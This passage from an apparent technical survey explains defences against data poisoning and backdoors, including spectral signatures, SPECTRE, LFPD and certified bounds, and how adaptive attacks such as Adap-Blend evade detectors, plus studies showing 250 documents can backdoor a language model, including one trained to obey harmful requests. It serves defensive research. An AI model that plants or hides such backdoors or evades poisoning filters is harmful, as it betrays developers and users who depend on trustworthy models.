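A simpler remedy is to score examples on several directions at once. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that summarise computer code. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average after filtering with ten or more directions, compared with 98% after filtering with one to three. When 5% or 10% was poisoned, the number of directions made no clear difference.

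### Estimating the clean covariance

The developer needs the covariance of the clean examples but doesn't know which examples are clean. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with robust estimation, a family of methods for measuring a distribution when some of the data may be corrupted.

SPECTRE first reduces each image's representation to its top $k$ directions, because the representations in its CIFAR-10 experiments had 4,096 numbers, far too many for estimating a covariance from 5,000 images. If $k$ is too small, the direction that separates the poison may be lost, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. No fixed value worked for every attack. With $k$ at 20, SPECTRE removed 77% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. It therefore tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score, which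 raised the average removed to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

The robust estimate assumes that the clean examples follow a Gaussian distribution, which fixes how often extreme values should occur. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the covariance of all the examples.
2. Look for a combination of squares and products of the measurements that varies more than a Gaussian with that covariance would allow.
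3. If there is one, set aside the examples with the most extreme values of it, and start again with the rest.

It stops when it finds no such excess. The examples it set aside are then scored with the rest, so a good example can be kept at this stage even if it was left out of the estimate.

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each example a quantum entropy score, or QUE score:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert - 1}\right)$$

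Here $\tilde{h}_i$ is the whitened representation, $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, and $I$ is the covariance they would have if every direction had a variance of 1. $\operatorname{Tr}(Q)$ keeps the total weight constant. $\alpha$ controls how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. All directions count equally when $\alpha$ is 0, and as $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use 4, which gives the second axis about 98% of the weight in the two-dimensional example.

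Using only the top direction can miss poisoned images, and so can giving all directions equal weight. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while the QUE score left none. In another test with 62 poisoned images, equal weighting left 22, while the QUE score left 5.

SPECTRE compares the classes' average scores to decide which class the adversary targeted, and removes examples only from that class. It picked the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

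The evidence for SPECTRE at this scale comes from experiments, because the theoretical guarantee for its robust estimate requires far more data. The guarantee needs on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $k$ is the number of directions and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 60 directions and 5% poison, that is roughly 1.44 million examples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

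### How the methods compare

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10, with "deer" as the target class. The last three columns show how many poisoned images each method removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
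| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Striped pattern | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Corner patches, clean-label | 250 | 93% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Corner patches, clean-label | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |

After SPECTRE, the pixel and striped attacks in the table succeeded less than 1% of the time. Spectral signatures did that well only against 500 images with the same pixel. Against 125 such images, spectral signatures removed about 187 images, all of them good. Removing 187 images at random would have caught four or five poisoned ones, so the poisoned images probably lay closer to the centre than average along the top direction. The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83%, though some of that rise may be chance, because the researchers retrained only once per defence.

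The comparison with activation clustering is harder to interpret. Hayase and colleagues helped the method by specifying which cluster held more poison. But they also removed only a fixed number of images, drawn at random from that cluster, while the original method can discard the whole cluster. Discarding the whole cluster might have increased recall, but also removed more good images.

SPECTRE did less well on some other pairs of classes. With 125 poisoned images and three different pixels, it removed fewer than half of the poisoned images in five of nine pairs, and none in two of them. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the two groups before the layer they examined.

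They also tested how much the robust estimate contributes. Of 250 poisoned images with two striped triggers, SPECTRE removed 10 without whitening, 115 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening helps somewhat because a poisoned example can still be far from the centre even if no direction stands out. In the two-dimensional example, its squared distance from the centre would be about 16 more than a typical clean example's. But with 60 directions, random variation alone gives clean examples a squared distance of about 60, give or take 11, so many poisoned examples would blend in. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves for a simplified case that filtering with ordinary whitening can fail to lower the share of poison at all.

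*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) independently compared SPECTRE, spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, averaging three runs. Across six established attacks, SPECTRE had a recall of 96% to 100% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Spectral signatures had a recall of 54% to 98% and a false positive rate of about 4%, while activation clustering's recall ranged from 0% to 100%. All three methods failed against attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to evade them. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found SPECTRE unreliable against an attack on small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones.

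A developer with a trusted set could skip the robust estimate. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) computes each class's mean and covariance from clean validation data and flags training examples that would be improbable under them. But if the trusted set has fewer examples of a class than the representation has dimensions, those examples will have no variance in some directions, and whitening would divide by zero.

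### How many examples to remove

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE rank examples by how suspicious they look, but the ranking doesn't show how many are poisoned. The developer has to choose how many to remove, usually 1.5 times an estimate of the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a class has 5,000 good examples and 250 poisoned ones, and the estimate is correct. The developer then removes 375 examples, and 125 of them are good even if the ranking puts every poisoned example at the top.

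| Estimate | Removed | Poisoned examples kept | Good examples removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 125 | 100% | 67% |
| 500 | 750 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,250 | 100% | 17% |

Underestimating the number of poisoned images can leave a working backdoor. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, the one-pixel attack succeeded 33% of the time with 62 poisoned images and 63% of the time with 125, so the 100 kept in the first row could be enough. If the estimate is too high, more good images are discarded. Hayase and colleagues found that once SPECTRE had removed as many images as the adversary had planted, removing more barely changed its recall.

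These results favour a generous budget if the developer has data to spare. But the experiments gave each method the true number of poisoned images, which a developer would not know. Also, any images removed from a class with no poison are clean. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and SPECTRE 1.5%, as one would expect if SPECTRE took the same share from one class instead of ten. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9% with spectral signatures and to 91.6% with SPECTRE.

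On code models, Le and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 78% of the time on average after they removed 10% of the data, and 67% after they removed 15%. The best of 28 combinations of amount of data removed, number of directions and model did better than the usual settings for code models in six of nine attacks. Against one attack with 5% poison, it left a success rate of 28%, compared with 98% for the usual settings. But Le and colleagues chose the best combination after seeing the results, so a developer facing an unknown attack should expect a smaller improvement.

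Across settings, recall predicted the drop in attack success poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.76, but a developer facing a real attack can't compute either measure.

Flagging more examples than were poisoned doesn't help if the method ranks the poisoned ones too low. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of about 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, enough to include all the poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it found none, while picking 135 at random would have found around 15.

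A developer can use a threshold instead of a fixed budget. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, flags examples whose projection on the top direction is significantly above the mean. A clean class might then lose only a few examples. But the developer still has to guess how far above the mean a good example can lie, and unusual good examples may lie as far above it as poisoned ones.

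## Can poisoned examples be made to look like clean ones?

An adversary can try to make poisoned examples look like clean ones. Most of the attacks described so far were designed without considering the filters they would face. An adaptive attack is a harder test because its designer knows the defence.

### Filters that failed

Filters for simple classifiers often remove examples that are far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main directions of the data, or poorly fitted by a trained model. These filters stopped older attacks, but an adversary who planned for them could raise the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, by adding 3% poisoned data. The filters rely on each poisoned example looking unusual by itself or having a high loss, and an adversary who coordinates the examples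 can avoid both.

Tan and Shokri (2020) attacked latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples have different representations. According to Qi and colleagues, attacks of this kind have made the two completely indistinguishable, but only when the adversary controls the training process. These attacks therefore matter most to developers who get a trained network from somebody else.

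Qi and colleagues asked whether an adversary who only contributes data could do something similar. They designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images each. The table includes SCAn, another detector that looks for separate groups within a class.

| Detector | Recall, Adap-Blend | Attack success rate | Recall, Adap-Patch | Attack success rate |
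|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 78.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE had caught nearly all the poisoned images in six older attacks. The spectral signatures method did best against the newer attacks, but it also removed 4.5% of the good images, so its recall was not far above that of random removal. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct two groups are, was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the older attacks. It was 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch, about what Chen and colleagues had found for classes with no poison.

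An adversary may not need to know which defence the developer uses. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their adversary knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and tried to keep the poisoned points close to the clean ones. They tested three defences: TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the lowest loss; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, a spectral method that looks for outliers in how each point would change the model. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence. The defences rely on poisoned points having larger errors than clean ones, and when this is false they discard good data.

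### What hiding costs the adversary

Defenders can reply that making a backdoor harder to detect also makes it less likely to change the model's prediction. A backdoor works when the model's response to the trigger is strong enough to override everything else in the image, and that strong response also separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off for Adap-Blend by varying how strongly the attack was concealed. They kept the number of poisoned images at 150 and filtered the data with SPECTRE each time. The top row shows the ordinary attack on which they based Adap-Blend.

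| Concealment | Attack success rate, no defence | SPECTRE's recall | Attack success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Slight | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Strong | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Stronger | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Strongest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Hiding did weaken the attack, from a success rate of 89.0% to 56.5% at the strongest setting. But an adversary would have no reason to go that far. SPECTRE already found nothing when the success rate was 74.1%, so escaping it completely cost about 15 points. The slight concealment in the second row cost nothing, yet SPECTRE's recall fell by almost a third. (Where the attack seems to succeed more often after filtering, the difference is probably chance variation between training runs.)

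The drop in success rate was even smaller for Adap-Patch, which succeeded 97.5% of the time when no defence was used, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary attack with a small patch as its trigger.

Hiding poisoned examples also limits how many an adversary can use. When Qi and colleagues increased the number to 1,000, both of their attacks became much easier to detect, because the model learned a strong response to the trigger despite the concealment. This helps defenders only somewhat, because a backdoor can work with 150 images, which is 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set.

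In the regression study, the undefended model's error was also lower when the adversary gave more weight to avoiding detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an adversary can make up for this by poisoning more points. That may take little extra effort if the data comes from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw.

These measurements cover small image classifiers and regression models, with the defences that existed when the researchers designed the attacks. They don't show how hard it would be to hide poisoned examples from a detector built in response to those attacks.

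### Detectors built in response

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch reduced the difference between poisoned and clean examples but did not remove it. Qi and colleagues still found some difference when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best boundary between the two groups. Using that knowledge may exaggerate the difference, but the result suggests that a better detector could find some of the poisoned images.

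LFPD, the detector that compares training examples with clean validation data, tries to make the difference larger. Guo and colleagues start from the fact that poisoned images share a trigger, so they should have small details in common even if the network represents them differently. For each image, the program finds the ten most distinct corners, meaning points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction. It then counts how many of these corners have a close match in another image. Training minimises

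$$\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, d(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j))$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that pulls together the representations of very similar images. In it, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ based on their matching corners, $d$ is the distance between their representations $\phi(x_i)$ and $\phi(x_j)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To avoid pulling together cats and dogs that merely look alike, the program sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless the similarity is higher than any it found between clean images of the two classes.

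Guo and colleagues tested LFPD on CIFAR-10 against Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and an older attack that SPECTRE had already caught in Qi and colleagues' tests. LFPD found every poisoned image in all three attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 0.3%. At that upper limit, it would wrongly flag about 150 clean images, roughly the number of poisoned ones, so precision could be as low as 50%. After the researchers trained the model to forget the flagged images, Adap-Blend's success rate fell from 84% to 5% and Adap-Patch's from 66% to 6%. CCA-UD, the density-based method, found no poisoned images in any of the three attacks.

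These results are a best case for LFPD. Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated poisoned from good images, which a developer could do only by already knowing which images were poisoned. The method also needs a clean validation set, and it would have less signal to detect if the trigger had no sharp details. Most importantly, the adversary in these tests had not planned for LFPD, and activation clustering and SPECTRE had also looked strong until somebody designed an attack against them.

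Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence for regression that needs no trusted set and no estimate of how many points are poisoned. It fits a model that predicts a range for each point and rejects points that fall too far outside their range. If the poisoned points disagree with the clean ones, the model becomes less certain and the ranges widen, which should protect clean points from rejection. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned, even against stealthy attacks. But here, too, the attacker did not know the defence.

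An attack that defeats one detector in a test may still fail against another, as LFPD's success against Adap-Blend shows. To show that no detector can catch an attack, one needs an argument that also covers detectors nobody has built yet.

### Bounding the damage after outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an approximate limit on the damage any attack could do to a linear classifier after a given filter has removed the outliers. Their filter keeps an example only if it is close enough to the centre of its class, measured both as ordinary distance and along the line that joins the centres of the two classes.

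Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the adversary adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones. To survive, each poisoned example must belong to the set $F$ of examples that the filter accepts. For any fixed model $\theta$, the loss on all the data, divided by $n$, is then at most

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $L(\theta; D_c)$ is the total loss on the clean data, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss on one example. The second term assumes that every poisoned example is as harmful as the filter allows. The developer trains the model with the lowest loss on all the data, so its loss can't be higher than $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. The smallest value of $U(\theta)$ therefore limits the damage from any attack.

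The limit depends on the dataset, because a filter that accepts all the clean examples may also accept harmful ones. Suppose each example is a single number $x$ with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the loss is $\max(0, 1 - y\theta x)$. The positive class is centred on +5 and the negative class on −5, and the filter accepts anything within 3 units of the centre of its class. The most harmful positive example it accepts is at +2. With $\theta = 0.5$, the loss there is 0, so the second term is 0 however many examples the adversary adds.

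If the centres move to +1 and −1, the same filter accepts an example at −2 labelled positive, although −2 is on the negative side. Its loss is 2, so the second term is 0.06 with 3% poison and 0.6 with 30%. A smaller $\theta$ would reduce this term, but the model would fit the clean data less well. A stricter filter would remove more good examples.

Real datasets show the same difference. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class, which a real developer would not know. On images of the digits 1 and 7, and on images of dogs and fish, test error stayed at or below 4% even with 30% poison. On IMDB film reviews, where the classes overlap much more, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23%.

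With centres estimated from the poisoned data, the two image datasets were still safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, an attack could move the centres enough to get more harmful examples accepted, and test error on the digits rose by 37 percentage points. A few poisoned examples barely move an average, but adding 30% makes them 23% of the data, and if they lie 10 units from the clean centre, they move the average by 2.3 units.

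The limit is approximate, partly because it uses the loss on the clean training data instead of on new data. It also covers only the model's average loss on clean inputs. An adversary who plants a backdoor wants that loss to stay low, so a low limit is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Is a backdoor different from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that detecting backdoors is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats were a backdoor, but someone could have innocently taken similar pictures of cats in hats.

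Some datasets contain such triggers even though no one has poisoned them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in the training data. Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose two developers have identical datasets with 100 cats in hats, one because the photographer likes hats and the other because an adversary added them. A detector that examines only the dataset must give both developers the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them. This argument resembles the one about two possible worlds behind the lethal dose conjecture. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof, but it is hard to see how a detector could tell the two cases apart without further information.

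A detector therefore has to assume something about how poisoned examples differ from good ones. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several kinds of defence:

| Defence | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poisoned examples have separate representations | An adaptive attack brings the representations together |
| Searches for a particular kind of trigger | The trigger is small or has a known shape | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
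| Jin and colleagues' grouping method | Poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones | Some clean-label poisons do help |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on rare features |

The last row helps explain why Deep Partition Aggregation has low accuracy on harder datasets, where most of its models are trained on no examples with a given rare feature.

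### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a yellow square. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of the model on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ of the training examples have it and the tested example is not among them. The output measures how strongly the model favours the recorded label. The strength of the feature is

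$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more training example with the feature changes the output. One more picture of a rare breed of dog may help a model recognise the breed, while one more picture with some grass in it changes very little.

The assumption is well justified. Before the attack, the model should classify stop signs with yellow squares correctly, and after a successful attack it should call them "speed limit". The output must therefore rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a detector should then flag the planted trigger first.

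This defence of the assumption is weaker than it may seem. An adversary could settle for a backdoor weaker than the strongest natural feature. The developer would still want to find it, because the adversary knows that the yellow square works, while perhaps nobody has noticed the natural trigger.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated a weight $w_{z,i}$, which shows how much including example $i$ in the training set raises the output on example $z$. For a group $G$ of $p$ examples out of $n$, the strength of the feature they share is approximately

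$$\frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in G} \left[ \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i} \right]$$

A group of examples can be measured by how much more its members support one another than other examples support them. Mutual support helps poisoned examples pass cross-validation, but under this measure it is the reason to suspect them.

Finding the exact group with the highest strength would take too long, so the program starts from random groups and swaps members as long as this increases the strength. It repeats this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores, and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

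The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger for four of the eight tested settings. A successful defence brings this accuracy close to the accuracy on clean images, which was 86% to 87% before filtering.

| Labels of poisoned images | Poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Jin and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
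| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight settings. Jin and colleagues' grouping method, which also uses how examples help one another rather than their representations, was slightly better in six of them and far worse in one. SPECTRE did much worse than in tests by its designers and by Qi and colleagues, which used the same dataset but a different network. A detector's results can therefore depend heavily on the setting.

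The assumption initially failed in one setting with 5% poison. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger so well that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but the researchers found the cause by looking at images they knew were poisoned.

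Khaddaj and colleagues' method removed 10% of the training data in most settings, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. On a dataset without a backdoor, the examples with the highest scores would all be good, and many might belong to small, distinctive groups, such as a rare breed of dog. They did not test the method against adaptive attacks.

### Filtering and robust learning

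Training a model to ignore triggers without first removing the poisoned examples may be no easier than detecting those examples. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that under certain conditions the two problems are about equally hard.

Manoj and Blum first ask when a backdoor is possible. If ordinary photographs never contain yellow squares, a model can give any answer on photographs that do without making a mistake on the ordinary ones. They define a model's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs it can treat this way. They prove that a backdoor of the kind they study can exist if this capacity is at least one for the triggers the adversary can use, and can't if it is zero.

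For a linear classifier, the capacity depends on how many dimensions the data leaves unused. If every clean example lies within 60 of 100 dimensions, the capacity is at least 40, because the adversary can put triggers in the other 40. The capacity can be zero if the data fills the whole space. The number of poisoned examples the attack needs doesn't grow with the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of a very large dataset can be tiny. This makes the poison harder for spectral methods to detect, because they need a wider gap between the clean and poisoned groups when poison is rarer.

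The connection between filtering and learning uses the robust loss, which counts an example as an error if any allowed trigger would make the model misclassify it:

$$\mathcal{L}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \max_{\text{trigger}} \mathbf{1}\left[h(\text{trigger}(x)) \neq y\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model and $S$ is the dataset. The allowed triggers never change the correct label, and one of them leaves the input unchanged.

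If a filter removes enough of the poisoned examples and keeps nearly all the clean ones, minimising the robust loss on the remaining data gives a model that triggers can't fool. Manoj and Blum prove this for datasets with up to one third poison. They also prove that a learning method that produces such a model from poisoned data can be turned into a filter when up to one sixth of the data is poisoned. For example, the model should classify a stop sign with a yellow square as "stop", which conflicts with the false label "speed limit" and lets the filter identify the example.

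The second result shows that cross-validation would be a good way to find these poisoned examples if its models could resist the trigger.

The robust loss can also reveal that a dataset contains poison, but not which examples are poisoned. To keep this loss low, the model must predict "stop" for a clean stop sign even if someone adds a yellow square, but "speed limit" for a poisoned stop sign with a square. A model that can't memorise every photograph separately can't do both, so the loss stays high. In Manoj and Blum's experiments on handwritten digits, the robust loss after training rose with the share of poison, as the theory predicts.

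Manoj and Blum's proofs do not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because the proofs rely on strong assumptions. They assume that there are only two classes, that the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and that some available model classifies all the clean data correctly. They also assume that the developer knows which kinds of trigger are possible. A developer who doesn't know whether to expect a square, a hat or an odd phrase can't calculate the robust loss. Even when the developer can calculate it, minimising it may take too much computation.

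### When most of the examples are bad

Many of the methods described so far treat the majority as normal. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar photographs of the same unfamiliar sign, 600 labelled "stop" and 400 labelled "speed limit". A method that trusts the majority removes the 400. This is correct if an adversary supplied them, but the dataset would be exactly the same if the adversary had supplied the 600, and the method would then remove the only good examples. A method that trusted the minority would instead be wrong when the adversary supplied the 400.

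Better clustering or voting can't solve this, because the data doesn't show which group is clean. The developer needs other information, such as a few independently verified photographs.

Many methods fail well before half of the data is bad. In a simulated example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some once about 24% of the data was poisoned. They think the poisoned points had pulled the model so close to them that the clean points had errors at least as large.

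An adversary can also poison most of the examples that teach a model about a trigger without poisoning most of the dataset. The hundred stop signs with yellow squares are 1% of the 10,000 photographs, but they may be nearly all of the photographs that have a yellow square. The model would then have almost no clean examples from which to learn what the square means.

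## Do these methods work on language-model and image-text data?

Most of the experiments described so far used classifiers that sort small images into ten or so classes. Language models learn from free text, and image-text models learn from captioned images. These datasets are far larger and have no fixed classes, and developers often compare examples using representations from a separate model.

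### What changes with free text

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare examples that share a label, but a web page has no label. If the developer treats the whole corpus as one class, the documents' representations will vary mainly by language, subject, and whether the text is prose or code. This variation can hide a poisoned group, as the first axis did in the two-dimensional example. The developer could instead group the documents by topic first, but would find the poison only if it happened to fit the grouping.

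Cross-validation could still work in principle, because a developer can measure how well a model trained on the other folds predicts the words of each held-out document. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Five folds take about four times as much as one training run on all the data, and the developer still has to train the final model. That may be practical for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a few thousand examples. It is hardly practical for pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage, in which the model learns from text collected across the public web.

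Developers can avoid any extra training by getting representations from an encoder, a model already trained to turn text or images into lists of numbers. The encoder usually hasn't been trained on the suspect data, so the poisoned examples can't have distorted it. But clustering relies on the network having learned the trigger, and the representations from an encoder that hasn't learned it may barely reflect it. Clustering then works only if the poisoned examples differ from the others in some way the encoder captures anyway, such as a shared phrase.

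### How small a poisoned group can be

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each size of model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

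For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, the poisoned share of documents is the same. To isolate the poisoned group, k-means needs that share to be at least about $0.64/d^2$, where $d$ is the group's distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a round clean cloud. Here, $d$ would have to be at least about 630. The lemma behind spectral signatures would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations, compared with 24 when 1% of the examples are poisoned. The lemma's condition is stricter than a detector needs, but real text is unlikely to come near either distance.

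A pointwise check might do better here, because much of each poisoned document was gibberish. A global method could also do better if it first found a small part of the corpus that held all the poison, since 250 documents would be 1% of a group of 25,000. But the poisoned documents shared no subject, so grouping by topic would probably scatter them.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data containing a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. Adding clean data may therefore make the poisoned examples harder to find without weakening the backdoor.

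If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, splitting the corpus might help. Three equal parts would each hold about 83 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. A vote among three models, one trained on each part as in Deep Partition Aggregation, might then resist the attack. But the adversary could plant 750 documents instead, and each model would learn from only a third of the text.

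The experiments don't show whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

### Insecure code with no trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on three models that write Python code from an English description. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary description with code that implemented it correctly but had a security flaw. There was no trigger, so the poisoned examples had no particular word or pattern in common. The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned.

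The table shows the results at 20%, when 240 examples were poisoned. The approximate counts for spectral signatures are calculated from the precision and recall Improta reports. Semgrep is a pointwise check that searches code for known unsafe patterns.

| Method | Model | Poisoned examples flagged | Good examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | CodeT5+ | 60 | 60 |
| Spectral signatures | AST-T5 | 30 | 90 |
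| Spectral signatures | CodeBERT | 4 | 115 |
| Semgrep | none needed | 149 | 38 |

Flagging 120 examples at random would catch 24 poisoned ones on average. Spectral signatures caught clearly more than that with CodeT5+, slightly more with AST-T5 and far fewer with CodeBERT. CodeBERT also wrote the worst code, and Improta suspects that its representations were too weak to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

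Improta tried four versions of activation clustering, combining two ways of compressing the representations with two clustering algorithms. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 with CodeT5+ and 0.40 with AST-T5. Flagging every example would have given an F1 score of 0.33, with 100% recall and 20% precision. On the clean training set, clustering flagged from 1% to 61% of the examples, depending on the version and the model, so a developer who removed the flagged examples could lose more than half of a clean dataset.

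Semgrep did better because the flaw was in the code itself, so a check that looks at each example separately can find it. It was still far from reliable. When 5% of the data was poisoned, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and flagged 80 good ones.

The evidence is limited because the dataset was tiny and the models were small by current standards. Improta measured how well the models wrote code but not how often they reproduced the flaws. If the attack worked poorly, the poisoned examples may have left little trace for a detector to find, as the weaker backdoors did on CIFAR-10.

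### Comparing pictures with their captions

Image-text pairs have an advantage over plain text because a program can check whether examples with similar pictures also have similar captions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters data with this comparison. It uses representations from CLIP, a public model with one encoder for images and one for text, so the developer doesn't have to train anything on the suspect data.

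One of its measures is called neighbour support. For each pair, TraceGuard finds the ten other pairs with the most similar images and averages how closely their captions match the caption in question:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle t_i, t_j \rangle$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of ten neighbours, $t_i$ is the representation of caption $i$, and $\langle t_i, t_j \rangle$ is the similarity of two captions, which is 1 if their representations are the same. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square has the caption "a speed limit sign". Nine of its neighbours are photographs of ordinary stop signs, whose captions each have a similarity of 0.4 to this caption, and the tenth is another poisoned pair with the same caption. The support is (9 × 0.4 + 1) / 10 = 0.46, while an accurate caption might have a support of 0.9.

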